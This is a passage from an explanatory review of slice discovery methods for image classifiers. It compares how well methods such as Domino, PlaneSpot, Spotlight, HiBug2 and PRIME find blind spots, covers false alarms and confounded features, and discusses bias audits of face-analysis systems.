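| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

(Barlow splits the images with a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions about single numbers in the embedding.)

The false discovery rates make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because they exclude any classifier for which a method covered no blind spot. The rates could not be calculated for the photographs because those classifiers probably had natural blind spots as well.

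PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues designed, found nearly nine in ten blind spots in the classifiers trained on synthetic images but fewer than half in those trained on photographs. Spotlight fell from about four in five to one in seven. The complexity of photographs is probably only part of the explanation, because the blind spots planted in the photograph classifiers were also milder. A performance gap of 20 points was enough to count as a blind spot there, whereas the synthetic-image classifiers failed on almost every image in their blind spots.

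Domino did better than Spotlight on the COCO photographs, after doing worse on the drawings of squares. Further experiments showed that this reversal was partly due to Domino's use of CLIP, whose training images are probably more like the photographs than the drawings. A ranking of methods on one kind of image may therefore not hold for another.

### What makes a blind spot hard to find

Every method did worse when a classifier had two or three blind spots than when it had one. Earlier benchmarks mostly planted a single blind spot, but a real classifier could have many. Missing one can also be harmful, since research cited by Plumb and colleagues found that techniques for fixing one blind spot often made the classifier worse on others.

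Narrow blind spots were also harder to find. On COCO, all four methods found "zebras" more easily than blind spots defined by two objects, such as "elephants with people". On the synthetic pictures, the same was true of every method except Spotlight. All four were less likely to find a blind spot that depended on whether the square was in the upper half of the picture.

Methods often find the right images but merge several blind spots into one slice. Among the synthetic blind spots that PlaneSpot failed to cover, an average of 57% of the images were in merged slices, compared with 33% to 39% for the other methods. An auditor looking at a slice of zebras and elephants with people might wrongly conclude that the classifier is bad at animals in general.

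Plumb and colleagues plotted PlaneSpot's two-dimensional embedding of the images for the ten cases where it had merged blind spots the most. In eight of them, a person could easily see the blind spots as separate groups, so the merging was usually caused by the clustering algorithm rather than the embedding.

The methods' performance also depends on their settings. Plumb and colleagues tuned each method on 20 extra synthetic classifiers whose blind spots they knew. PlaneSpot's discovery rate was 0.57 with no weight on the classifier's confidence and 0.95 with a small weight. Domino's was 0.48 with γ = 5 and 0.72 with γ = 10. Spotlight's was 0.88 with a minimum size of 0.01 or 0.02, but fell to about half with a minimum of 0.005 or 0.04.

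An auditor with a real classifier has no list of known blind spots to use for tuning a method's settings. There may not be a single best setting. Spotlight's two good settings performed equally well on average, but one was better at finding narrow blind spots and the other at finding broad ones.

### A re-test in 2026

Konforti and colleagues reran several older methods when they introduced CB-SLICE, their method for networks that predict named concepts before the label. The results below are for ordinary networks, on which CB-SLICE does not work.

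The re-test included *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025), which does not use clustering. In HiBug2, a language model proposes attributes, such as the colour of an object or the clutter behind it, and tags every image with them. An algorithm then searches for combinations of tags on which the classifier has low accuracy, much as SliceLine searches a table. Konforti and colleagues gave HiBug2 correct concept labels instead of a language model's tags, an advantage the other methods did not have. They also included k-means, a standard clustering algorithm that ignores the classifier's errors.

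Each of the four datasets has two planted blind spots. In MetaShift, most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. In MNIST-Sum, where the network adds two handwritten digits, the pair 1 and 1 is usually red and the pair 2 and 2 is rare. The table shows average precision-at-10.

| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
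| CelebA | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| MetaShift | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Domino performed best overall, while Spotlight did no better than an algorithm that doesn't use information about errors. Spotlight may have had too few slices, though, because Konforti and colleagues set the number with the silhouette score, which gave it only two or three per dataset. Domino had between four and 14, compared with the 25 groups its designers fit.

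The top ten images can make a slice look better than it is. On Waterbirds, about half of the top ten images in Domino's best-matching slices belonged to the planted blind spots, but only 5% of all the images in those slices did. On MetaShift, the corresponding share was 58%.

The datasets also differ in how severe the errors were. The CelebA network, which classified faces as male or female, was right on 95.6% of blond men and 98.9% of other men. This difference would not have counted as a blind spot in Domino's benchmark, which required a gap of at least 10 points. The MNIST-Sum network got every pair of 2s wrong, but only 25 of the 3,775 validation images showed that pair, which makes the failure easy to overlook.

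### Do planted blind spots resemble natural ones?

Plumb and colleagues mislabeled every training image of one kind, an error people are unlikely to make. They chose this method because less extreme ones often failed to create blind spots. When they flipped half of the labels in the chosen groups, only 36 of 50 synthetic classifiers learned the intended blind spots, and when they flipped 30%, only five did. Leaving the chosen images out of training worked for none of the 50, apparently because the networks learned what a square looks like from the remaining images.

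Blind spots created by wrong labels are probably easier to find than natural ones. A network that is wrong on nearly all striped blue squares with orange text, and right on nearly everything else, must have learned to recognise that combination, so its embedding will tend to separate those images from the rest. The embedding may not separate the images in a natural blind spot, such as the faint fractures in the earlier example.

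Researchers can also plant only blind spots that they can name and label. *GH-ESD* (2025) criticises existing benchmarks for relying mainly on simplified spurious correlations such as those in Waterbirds and CelebA. Even a planted blind spot may not match its name exactly. A classifier that does badly on "zebras" might fail only on distant zebras, and COCO's labels would not reveal this.

These problems would mostly inflate the methods' measured performance, while the lack of credit for natural blind spots lowers it. The rates in this section are therefore better evidence about which conditions are difficult than about how much an auditor will find. Plumb and colleagues warn against reading the SpotCheck rates as estimates for realistic images.

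Another proposed test doesn't require planted blind spots. Someone looks at a slice and writes down a hypothesis, such as "the classifier does badly on zebras outside". Researchers then collect new pictures of zebras outside and measure the classifier's accuracy on them. This shows how many hypotheses are right, but not how many blind spots the method missed.

### When the test labels are wrong

A slice can be coherent and have a high error rate because of inconsistent labels rather than a blind spot. Suppose a test set contains 100 photographs of hot dogs, and the labellers, who disagreed about whether a hot dog is a sandwich, labelled 60 as sandwiches and 40 as something else. A classifier that calls all of them sandwiches is 60% accurate on hot dogs, and a slice discovery method may well report them as a slice.

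Eyuboglu and colleagues give other reasons why label mistakes collect in one kind of image. A labelling program may work only on images from one type of scanner, or people may label street signs from a country they do not know. The researchers discuss these mistakes as flaws in training data, which can cause real blind spots. The same mistakes in test data can make a correct classifier look wrong. Guo's ImageNet results suggest that the problem may be common.

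Relabelling can separate the two cases, but it has to include images that the classifier apparently got right. If reviewers recheck only the errors, accuracy can go up but never down, because they will not find images where the label and the classifier are wrong in the same way. It also helps to hide the classifier's answers from the reviewers and have them recheck some comparable images from outside the slice.

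### False alarms from many comparisons

Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate and has no blind spots, so that its errors are scattered at random. In a group of 20 images, the average number of errors is two. The probability of six or more is

1 − Σ C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.011,

where the sum runs over k from 0 to 5 and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 20. An auditor who checks one such group and finds six errors has good reason to be suspicious. One who checks 1,000 groups should expect about 11 with at least six errors. Each would have an accuracy of 70% or less, and each might have a plausible name, such as "dogs on sofas in the evening".

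Automated methods can easily make tens of thousands of comparisons. Twenty attributes with four possible tags each give 72,960 combinations of three tags. Chen and colleagues searched such combinations for a network that classifies five kinds of bear. They reported 1,086 "error slices", which were combinations with at least ten images and an accuracy at least 20 percentage points below the network's overall accuracy. For a classifier that is 78% accurate overall, about 5% of random groups of ten images would have an accuracy at least 20 points below that.

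Chance is unlikely to explain all 1,086. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues added about 500 training images that matched the worst slices. The network's accuracy on separate test images rose from 78.0% to 83.9%, compared with 81.7% when they added random images. At least some of the slices must have reflected real weaknesses, but this result does not show which ones.

Clustering methods have the same problem, but it is harder to calculate. When Spotlight searches for the group with the highest loss, it implicitly compares a vast number of overlapping groups. It will return a group even if the errors are scattered at random.

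### Checking slices on separate images

The usual remedy is to divide the labelled images into two sets, search for slices in one, and measure the classifier's accuracy on those slices in the other. In Domino's benchmark, for example, each method forms its slices on validation images and then sorts a separate set of test images into them.

The 11 false alarms in the example above came from chance, so they are unlikely to recur. If each one describes a kind of image and the second set has 20 images of that kind, only about 1% of the false alarms will again have six or more errors. But the check also rejects some real blind spots. If the true accuracy on some kind of image is 70%, a new group of 20 will have six or more errors only 58% of the time.

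The rule that assigns new images to a slice must not use the classifier's predictions. Otherwise it can select the new errors, and the slice will have low accuracy in the second set too. A description such as "zebras outside" avoids this problem if the person applying it cannot see the predictions.

### Decoys

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a way to estimate how many findings are due to chance. They developed and tested it for language models, but the calculation needs only a list of errors and a list of yes/no properties. An image audit could use properties such as "taken at night", provided the auditor chose them before looking at the errors.

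Their procedure, JANUS, first measures how much the error rate differs between examples with and without each property. It then creates decoys by shuffling a property's yes/no values among the examples. A decoy has as many yeses as the original but no real connection with the errors. For any threshold, the estimated share of false findings is

(L ÷ K) × D ÷ R,

where L is the number of real properties, K the number of decoys, and R and D the numbers of properties and decoys whose difference reaches the threshold. Suppose that 8 of 40 properties and 2 of 100 decoys reach 15 percentage points. About 0.8 properties should do so by chance, which is 10% of the 8. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. It then checks the selected properties on separate examples, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least 10 points.

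In a test of 160 questions about linked tables, JANUS confirmed six of ten candidate patterns. Five of the six reflected the same difficulty, long chains of lookups, which the researchers had built into the questions. JANUS confirmed no patterns on two public benchmarks.

The decoys had no clear advantage over the older Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses, which selected the same six patterns at the same 10% setting. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained, JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of runs, depending on the audit, compared with 1.4% to 1.6% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 cut the 8.5% rate by more than half.

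Both sets of results come from samples of only 115 to 160 questions, which also makes real patterns harder to find. In simulations of the same size, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. It found a pattern in about 80% of simulations only when the difference was 36 to 47 points. Patterns in common kinds of image would be easier to find in a test set with thousands of pictures, but such a set may still contain only a few dozen pictures of a rare kind.

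## Why a group of similar errors does not show its cause

A slice whose low accuracy holds up on separate images is probably not a fluke, but an auditor can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that tests software for self-driving cars on dashboard-camera photographs. Suppose a slice discovery method returns photographs in which the software missed a stop sign, and most of them show snow. The company might collect more photographs in snowy regions or delay its launch there. If the software works just as well in snow, that effort is wasted, and retraining could make the software worse on other images.

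Someone looking at this slice could come to believe three different things, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The classifier underperforms on stop signs in snow. | Its accuracy on all the snowy photographs, or a fair sample of them, compared with other photographs of stop signs |
| Snow makes it miss the sign. | Its accuracy on photographs that differ in snow but are otherwise alike |
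| It misses signs in snow because the training data had too few snowy photographs. | The results of retraining it on data that differ only in the number of snowy photographs |

A group of errors on snowy photographs does not by itself show that the classifier does worse in snow, that snow causes the errors, or that the training data had too little snow. A classifier can do badly on snowy photographs for some reason other than the snow, and snow can cause errors even when the training data included plenty of it.

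### Slices that leave out the successes

The earlier example of zebras with people, from Plumb and colleagues, shows how a slice can mislead about accuracy. Suppose the test set has 500 photographs of zebras, 200 of them with people, and the classifier misses 10% of the zebras with or without people. It then misses 20 zebras with people and 30 without. A method that returns only those 20 missed photographs with people gives a coherent slice with an accuracy of 0%, although the presence of people does not change the classifier's error rate.

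The auditor needs to know how common errors are among images that fit the description "zebras with people", but a set of errors can only reveal how common the description is among errors. The two are related by

P(error | people) = P(error) × P(people | error) ÷ P(people).

Here people appear in 40% of the errors and in 40% of all the zebra photographs, so the error rate with people is 0.1 × 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 0.1, the same as the overall rate. The auditor cannot calculate this from the slice without also knowing how often people appear in the photographs the classifier got right.

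Johnson and colleagues suspect that slice discovery methods tend to produce misleading slices of this kind because the methods are designed to return images with high error. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats slice discovery as a source of hypotheses and introduces a separate system that tests a hypothesis by looking for every example that fits it.

Such a test needs accurate tags. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) ran a general-purpose classifier on the 202,599 celebrity photographs in CelebA and checked whether its answer was "person". It was right 94.4% of the time, but it was wrong on 69% of the 2,947 pictures that CelebA labels as women in hats. When the researchers tagged the pictures with CLIP instead, 7,393 were tagged as women in hats, and the classifier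 was wrong on only 38% of them. At least 60% of those tags must have been wrong, and the wrongly tagged pictures made the error rate look much lower. After the researchers corrected for CLIP's estimated mistakes, the rate rose to 61%.

Gannamaneni and colleagues also ran Domino, Spotlight and a third method, SVM-FD, on the same classifier. The top slices had error rates of 62%, 92% and 43%, against 5.6% overall, but none closely matched any of the five worst groups that CelebA's labels could define. The best match was between Spotlight's slice and one of the groups of people in hats. Of the images in either, 32% were in both. Domino's slice contained 64% of all the classifier's errors, which are unlikely to have a single explanation. The researchers compared samples from each slice with other images and found it hard to say what set any slice apart. The slices may still contain real weaknesses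 that CelebA's labels don't describe.

### Do slices lead people to correct hypotheses?

Johnson and colleagues tested this. They trained a network on COCO to recognise which of 91 kinds of object a photograph contains, without planting any blind spots. For each of five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot, and four random sets of errors, making 60 slices in total. Every photograph in a slice contained the object, so an error meant the network had missed it.

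The 15 participants were computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each looked at 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, they saw 20 images with the errors outlined in red, described one kind of image that matched as many of the 20 as possible, and marked the images that matched. Three participants saw each slice, and together the participants wrote 180 of these descriptions, or hypotheses.

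To test a hypothesis such as "people feeding a giraffe", the researchers had CLIP rank the test images by how well they matched it. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fit the description, without knowing how often the network was wrong on them. They found at least 15 images for 136 of the hypotheses, which they considered enough for a test. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network was at least 20 percentage points less accurate on these images than on the 100 images that CLIP ranked as best matching the object's name.

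| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Images matching the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |

Participants also found the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than the random errors. But the only statistically significant difference in the correctness of their hypotheses was between Domino and the random errors. About half the hypotheses from PlaneSpot's slices were wrong, even though these slices seemed as coherent as Domino's.

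Within the slices from the two methods, coherence did not predict correctness. The correlation between the number of matching images and whether the hypothesis was correct was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all the hypotheses from these slices. The zebra example shows how this can happen, since all the images in a slice can match a description of something the classifier handles well. (Coherence in the stricter sense that the images are all wrong for the same reason might be more informative, but nobody can judge that just by looking at them.)

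Participants often described the same slice differently. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and for 30% all three descriptions were different. This count was lenient because two people compared the descriptions, and a pair counted as equivalent if either judge thought so. For one slice, all three participants said that the network did badly on broccoli on pizza, but the cause might have been the melted cheese, the small pieces, or the pizza taking up most of the picture.

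The percentages of correct hypotheses are approximate, because they depend on how the researchers chose the test images. For example, the network recognised 58% of all the broccoli photographs but 88% of the 100 that CLIP ranked highest, perhaps because CLIP ranks pictures higher when the object is in full view. When the researchers used all photographs of the object as the comparison, the shares of correct hypotheses fell to 53% for Domino, 41% for PlaneSpot and 20% for random errors. When they ranked the images another way, the shares rose to 89%, 67% and 48%. The order of the methods stayed the same, and coherence never predicted correctness.

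The study also covered only one network and five kinds of everyday object. The participants were students. People who know the images well, such as radiologists, might interpret slices differently. The 44 hypotheses that the researchers could not test probably described rarer kinds of image, so the results provide less evidence about those. The instruction to describe a single kind of image also affected participants' descriptions. In a pilot study without it, they often joined two kinds with "or", such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes with a striped animal.

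### Later user studies

Several participants in that study wanted to see more of the images outside the slice. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) gave 26 non-experts a similar view, with correctly and incorrectly classified images of the same class side by side. The participants wrote down what the incorrect ones tended to contain. CLIP then split the images according to this description, and the participants saw a score for how well the split separated errors from successes. They could revise the description and try again.

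The researchers then retrained the classifier to do well both on images that fit the description and on those that did not. With each participant's best description, worst-group accuracy averaged 69.8% on Waterbirds and 83.6% on CelebA, compared with 63.4% and 31.1% after ordinary training. These averages are somewhat optimistic because identifying the best description required group labels that an auditor would not normally have. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose but average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 84.1%.

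The descriptions still varied widely. In CelebA, where the known problem was with blond men, the participants' best descriptions included "men", "short hair", "smiles" and "white backgrounds". Retraining with a description can improve the classifier even if the description doesn't name the cause of its errors. For instance, most blond men have short hair, so retraining with "short hair" could reduce errors on blond men even if the classifier had never responded to hair length.

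Other recent tools also let people test their own ideas. With *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), an expert can describe a suspected weakness in words and see how often the system fails on matching images. All six experts who tried the tool in *VibE* (2025) found it valuable, particularly for checking hypotheses. In a study of HiBug2 by Chen and colleagues, all four participants preferred it to an earlier version for coherence, coverage, usefulness and overall experience. But users liking a tool is weak evidence that it leads them to correct hypotheses. The students in the 2023 study found PlaneSpot's slices about as easy to describe as Domino's, but half of what they wrote about them was wrong.

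### Snow or dusk?

Even a correct hypothesis can name the wrong feature. Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs of stop signs, and a classifier recognises the following shares of them:

| | Clear | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% of 900 | 90% of 10 |
| Dusk | 30% of 10 | 30% of 80 |

The classifier gets 85% of all 1,000 photographs right. It gets only 33 of the 90 photographs with snow right (37%), and 27 of the 90 taken at dusk (30%). "The classifier does badly in snow" and "the classifier does badly at dusk" would therefore both easily count as correct by the 20-point standard.

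Comparing images with and without each feature does not identify the cause either. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines an "error attribute" as one where a model does significantly worse on images of a class with the attribute than on those without it. In this example, accuracy is 89% without snow and 90% without dusk, so snow and dusk both qualify. *GH-ESD* instead looks for errors that become steadily more common the more strongly images fit a hypothesis. But if heavier snow tends to come with darker skies, errors will increase with the snow even if only the darkness causes them.

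The two rare combinations make it possible to separate the effect of snow from the effect of light. The classifier recognises 90% of the signs by day and 30% at dusk, with or without snow. Snow only seemed to matter because 80 of the 90 snowy photographs were taken at dusk. If a company collected daytime photographs of snow to fix the problem, its cars would still miss signs at dusk, even in places where it never snows.

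Ten photographs of snow by day are enough because the effect of dusk is large. If the true accuracy on such photographs were 30%, the classifier would get nine or more out of ten right only about once in 7,000 tries. If it were 70%, this would happen 15% of the time, and the auditor would need more photographs to rule it out.

Someone looking at a slice of errors would probably not notice any of this. Apart from errors on clear days, the classifier missed 56 signs in snow at dusk, seven at clear dusk and one in snow by day. The nine signs it recognised in snow by day are the best evidence that snow is harmless, but a method that selects only errors leaves them out. Nearly all of twenty images from such a slice would show snow at dusk. One viewer could reasonably describe them as "snow", another as "dusk" and a third as "winter evenings", which may be one reason participants in the user study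 disagreed so often.

### Why the informative combinations are missing

Real test sets often have even fewer images of the rare combinations, and sometimes none. Snow falls mostly in winter, when the days are short, and all 80 photographs of snow at dusk might come from one drive on one evening. Each added yes/no feature also doubles the number of combinations. Ten features have 1,024, so a test set of 10,000 images would have only about ten of each even if they were evenly spread. *FailureAtlas* (2025) notes that methods limited to an existing test set have uneven coverage and difficulty isolating the precise factors behind failures.

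If the test set had no photographs of snow by day or of clear dusk, snow and dusk would always appear together, and no analysis of the test set could separate their effects. Demirel, Maiorca and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift*, call such features "support-confounded". They study programs that generate images, but the same problem arises in any collection where features appear only in fixed combinations. They also find that the smallest set of combinations that avoids the problem consists of one reference combination, such as a clear day, and every combination that differs from it in a single feature.

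Changing one feature at a time from its reference value means testing 11 combinations of ten yes/no features instead of 1,024. But this shows what each feature does only when all the others are at their reference values. If snow caused errors only in the dark, perhaps because the flakes reflect the headlights, photographs of clear days, snowy days and clear nights would not reveal it.

Even with all four combinations, "dusk" covers several things that change together, including the brightness and colour of the light, headlight glare and blur from longer exposures. The auditor can compare only the features that someone has thought to record.

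### Skin shade and hair length

Audits of face-analysis systems have the same problem. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) describes a test by NIST, the US standards agency, in which face-recognition systems more often failed to match two photographs of the same person if that person was Asian. The typical time between the two photographs also differed between groups, which might explain the gap. One solution is to compare only cases where such a factor is the same, but this can hide real problems. For example, poor lighting affects face detection more for people with darker skin, and a test that used only good lighting would miss this.

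In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues looked for a similar problem in the parliamentary portraits from Gender Shades. They noticed that almost none of the lighter-skinned women had short hair. A classifier that tended to label people with short hair as men would therefore make more mistakes on the darker-skinned women, even if skin did not affect its output.

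They trained two classifiers, and both did worst on darker-skinned women in the portraits, as the commercial services had. They then generated artificial faces in matched sets of eight, covering every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. On these faces, skin shade had a negligible effect on errors. Both classifiers made more errors on women with short hair than on women with longer hair. Age and facial hair also affected errors.

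The result from the portraits suggests adding darker-skinned women to the training data, while the result from the artificial faces suggests adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin shade. Whatever the reason, the classifiers still misclassified darker-skinned women in the portraits more often. A person is no better off if a system misclassifies her because of a hairstyle common in her group rather than because of her skin shade.

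The matching was also imperfect. The image generator often added a beard when the researchers lengthened a man's hair, and it tended to add earrings when they made a darker-skinned face look more female. The earrings may have made those women easier to classify and so hidden an effect of skin shade. All four researchers were affiliated with Amazon Web Services and did not test any commercial system. A follow-up to Gender Shades had found disparities in Amazon's face-analysis service.

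### From the feature to the training data

Suppose the auditor has established that dusk, not snow, makes the classifier miss stop signs. Any of the three common flaws in training data could be responsible: too few photographs taken at dusk, labellers who overlooked signs in dim pictures, or a bright sky that served as a spurious cue for stop signs. Each flaw needs a different remedy, but all three could produce the same test results.

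The problem might also lie outside the training data, since a sign in a dark photograph may be hard for anyone to see. *No Fair Lunch* (2023), a paper on medical imaging, warns that a disease may not be equally predictable in every group of patients, so a gap in accuracy is not in itself a meaningful measure of bias in the algorithm. For example, if doctors in one place refer patients for a scan later than doctors elsewhere, the disease will look different in the two places.

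Jones and Glocker (2025) argue in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that conflicting causal explanations can always be constructed for the same training data. They distinguish cases where a disease looks different between groups, where it is more common in one group than another, and where the groups' images were labelled by different standards. Each case may need a different remedy, and choosing the right one requires knowing how the data were produced, such as who referred the patients and who wrote the labels.

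The same flaw in the training data can also have very different effects. Jones and Glocker tested 11 combinations of a medical image dataset and a way of dividing its patients into two groups, such as chest X-rays divided by sex. For each combination, they relabelled a random 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy, then trained disease classifiers on the data. Accuracy did not fall significantly when a network could not easily tell from the images which group a patient belonged to (an AUROC below 0.9), but when it could, accuracy tended to fall more for the group with the wrong labels.

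A network can apply a separate rule to a group only if it can recognise the group. Sex is hard to recognise from photographs of the retina, so a network has to treat men and women alike, and the correct labels for men largely make up for the wrong labels for women. Sex is easy to recognise on chest X-rays, so there the network can learn the wrong labels as a rule for women only. An auditor who finds no gap between two groups therefore cannot conclude that their labels are equally good. Finding the cause of a gap takes a retraining experiment like the one Zech and colleagues ran with unequal pneumonia rates.

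## Describing groups of errors with captions and language models

Describing slices takes people time, and the participants who looked at slices from Domino and PlaneSpot often described the same slice differently. Several methods instead use models trained on images and text to produce the descriptions. Some find a group of errors first and then look for words that fit it. Others first list properties such as "snow" or "at night", record which images have each one, and then measure the classifier's accuracy on combinations of these properties.

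### Domino: matching a group to a phrase

After grouping the images, Domino chooses a phrase for each group from a list of thousands by comparing CLIP's embeddings of the phrases with those of the images.

To describe a slice, Domino first averages the embeddings of its images, giving more weight to those that belong to it most strongly. It then subtracts the average embedding of all images in the slice's most common class. Finally, it takes the dot product of the difference with each phrase's embedding and returns the phrase with the highest result.

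Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the first high for dogs and the second high for snow. The phrase "dog" is (1, 0) and "snow" is (0, 1). A slice of dog images averages (0.8, 0.5), and all dog images average (0.8, 0.1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (0, 0.4), so "snow" scores 0.4 and "dog" scores 0. Without the subtraction, "dog" would score 0.8 and "snow" 0.5, so the description would only give the class, which the auditor already knows.

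Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the descriptions on photographs with planted blind spots. Domino ranked the correct name or a synonym first for 34.7% of blind spots from rare kinds of image, 41.0% of those from spurious cues and 39.0% of those from wrong labels. The correct name was among the top ten phrases in 57.4%, 55.4% and 48.7% of cases, respectively. These rates are far better than chance, but an auditor who trusted the first phrase would be misled in most cases.

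Some of the phrases are useless. Chen and colleagues cite "a photo of setup by banana" from an earlier evaluation, and in their own comparison, Domino produced "van" and "delivery" for a picture of a van. Gannamaneni and colleagues also found Domino's descriptions too generic to show what set a slice apart.

### Bias-to-Text: keywords from captions

*Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) introduced Bias-to-Text, a method that doesn't need the fixed list of phrases. For a given class, a captioning program writes a sentence about each image that the classifier got wrong, and a second program extracts keywords from these sentences. For blond people whom a classifier labelled as not blond, one keyword is "man".

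A word may be common in the captions of errors only because it is common in all captions. Bias-to-Text therefore gives each keyword a score:

score = average similarity to the misclassified images − average similarity to the correctly classified images.

The similarities come from CLIP. The score guards against the mistake in the earlier zebra example, because "people" would score about zero if people appeared equally often in the errors and the successes. For waterbirds, "bamboo" scored 2.85 and "bird" scored −0.09.

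Across the waterbird keywords, the score had a correlation of −0.95 with a measure of the classifier's accuracy on images resembling the keyword. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a strong correlation was almost inevitable when both were calculated by comparing CLIP's similarities for the same correctly and incorrectly classified images.

Retraining provides better support. Kim and colleagues used the keywords to sort training images into groups and retrained the Waterbirds classifier to do well on every group. Worst-group accuracy was 90.7%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% with the dataset's own group labels.

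The more specific keywords depend on the captioning program. All five programs tested produced "man", "forest", "bamboo" and "beach", but only three produced "ocean" and only one produced "lake". On ImageNet, the keyword "flower" described images of ants that a classifier misclassified as bees, which suggests a spurious cue. A keyword can also point to a fault in the test set. The keyword "bee" described images that ImageNet labels "fly", and some of them showed bees.

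### PRIME: tags before errors

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) reversed the order in *PRIME* because they doubted that images close together in an embedding share properties a person would name. They tested this with CelebA's 40 labelled attributes and CLIP's embeddings. Two pictures that shared at least five attributes were farther apart than two random pictures 34% of the time. If shared attributes made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

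PRIME starts by running a tagging program on every image, which might give a photograph of a fox the tags "orange", "grass" and "walking". It handles each class separately and drops rare tags, which usually leaves about 100. It then tries every combination of up to four tags and keeps those that meet three conditions:

- Enough images have all the tags, for example at least 30.
- Accuracy on these images is well below the accuracy for the whole class, for example by 30 percentage points.
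- Every tag is needed. Removing any one of them must raise accuracy by at least 10 points for a pair, 5 for a set of three and 2.5 for a set of four.

Without the last condition, the list would fill up with descriptions of real problems that include irrelevant tags. On Living17, which has 88,400 pictures in 17 broad animal classes, the search took less than five minutes and returned 132 combinations.

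One combination for apes was "black", "hang" and "branch". The classifier recognised 86.2% of all apes but only 41.9% of those with all three tags. A hundred tags allow about four million combinations of up to four, so some could look bad by chance. Rezaei and colleagues therefore measured accuracy again on images that the search had not used:

| Tags | Accuracy on new images of apes |
|---|---|
| black, hang, branch | 41.2% |
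| black, branch | 54.7% |
| black, hang | 56.3% |
| hang, branch | 56.3% |
| branch | 69.2% |
| hang | 70.1% |
| black | 73.2% |

Accuracy was almost exactly as low on new images. Across all the three-tag combinations on Living17, accuracy on new images averaged 27 points below normal, compared with 17 points for two of the tags and 8 for one. In another test, an image generator produced 50 pictures for each of several descriptions, and the classifier did worse on the pictures whose descriptions PRIME had marked as hard.

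### HiBug2 and lists fixed in advance

A general tagging program produces the tags it was trained on, which may have little to do with a particular classifier's mistakes. HiBug2 instead uses one of OpenAI's GPT models to generate attributes suited to the task. The model compares pairs of images and lists how they differ, and suggests properties that could make two similar classes hard to tell apart. The attributes cover the main object, the background and properties of the whole image, such as sharpness. Each attribute has a fixed set of tags, and every image gets one tag from each set.

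HiBug2 then searches the combinations in order of length and, like SliceLine, skips those certain to have too few images. This made the search 510 times as fast as brute force for combinations of four attributes. Finally, HiBug2 removes any combination on which the classifier does better than it does on a shorter version of the same description.

Chen and colleagues found 1,086 error slices for one bear classifier, 499 when they used CLIP as the classifier, and 384 for a similar model called BLIP. The first classifier tended to confuse white teddy bears that held nothing with polar bears. The worst tenth of the slices overlapped by only 31% across the three models, so the descriptions depend on which classifier made the errors.

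Chen and colleagues tested whether the descriptions generalise by using them to predict new weaknesses. One method replaced a tag in a known error slice with the most similar alternative, and the other asked GPT for combinations of tags likely to cause errors. Accuracy on the predicted slices was 7.6% lower than normal with the first method and 18.4% lower with the second. The predictions were better than guesses, but many presumably fell short of the 20-point gap that defines an error slice in HiBug2.

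Gannamaneni and colleagues leave the choice of attributes to people. For a self-driving car, safety experts already specify the conditions it must handle, and an audit can use the same list. CLIP tags each image on these attributes, and SliceLine searches combinations of them for weaknesses. The researchers acknowledge that the search can find only weaknesses that involve the chosen attributes.

Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags will hardly change a slice's average accuracy. That is true of a few, but the earlier example of women in hats shows how badly many wrong tags can hide a weakness. Gannamaneni and colleagues have people check 60 images per attribute and then estimate the true error rate as

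(q × E₁ − (1 − p) × E₀) ÷ (p + q − 1).

E₁ and E₀ are the classifier's error rates on images with and without the tag, p is the share of tagged images that really have the property, and q is the share of untagged images that really lack it. If only half the images tagged "hat" show a hat, no untagged image does, and the error rates are 35% with the tag and 5% without it, the estimated error rate on images that show a hat is (0.35 − 0.5 × 0.05) ÷ 0.5 = 65%.

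When p + q is close to 1, the tag provides almost no information and the method discards the slice. This removed the top result for CelebA, people with pale skin and hats, because CLIP is bad at recognising pale skin. The corrected estimate can be too high, since the method assumes that the classifier does equally well on correctly and incorrectly tagged images of the same kind. For people with hats and no beards, the error rate was 33% with CLIP's tags, 69% after correction and 51% with CelebA's own labels.

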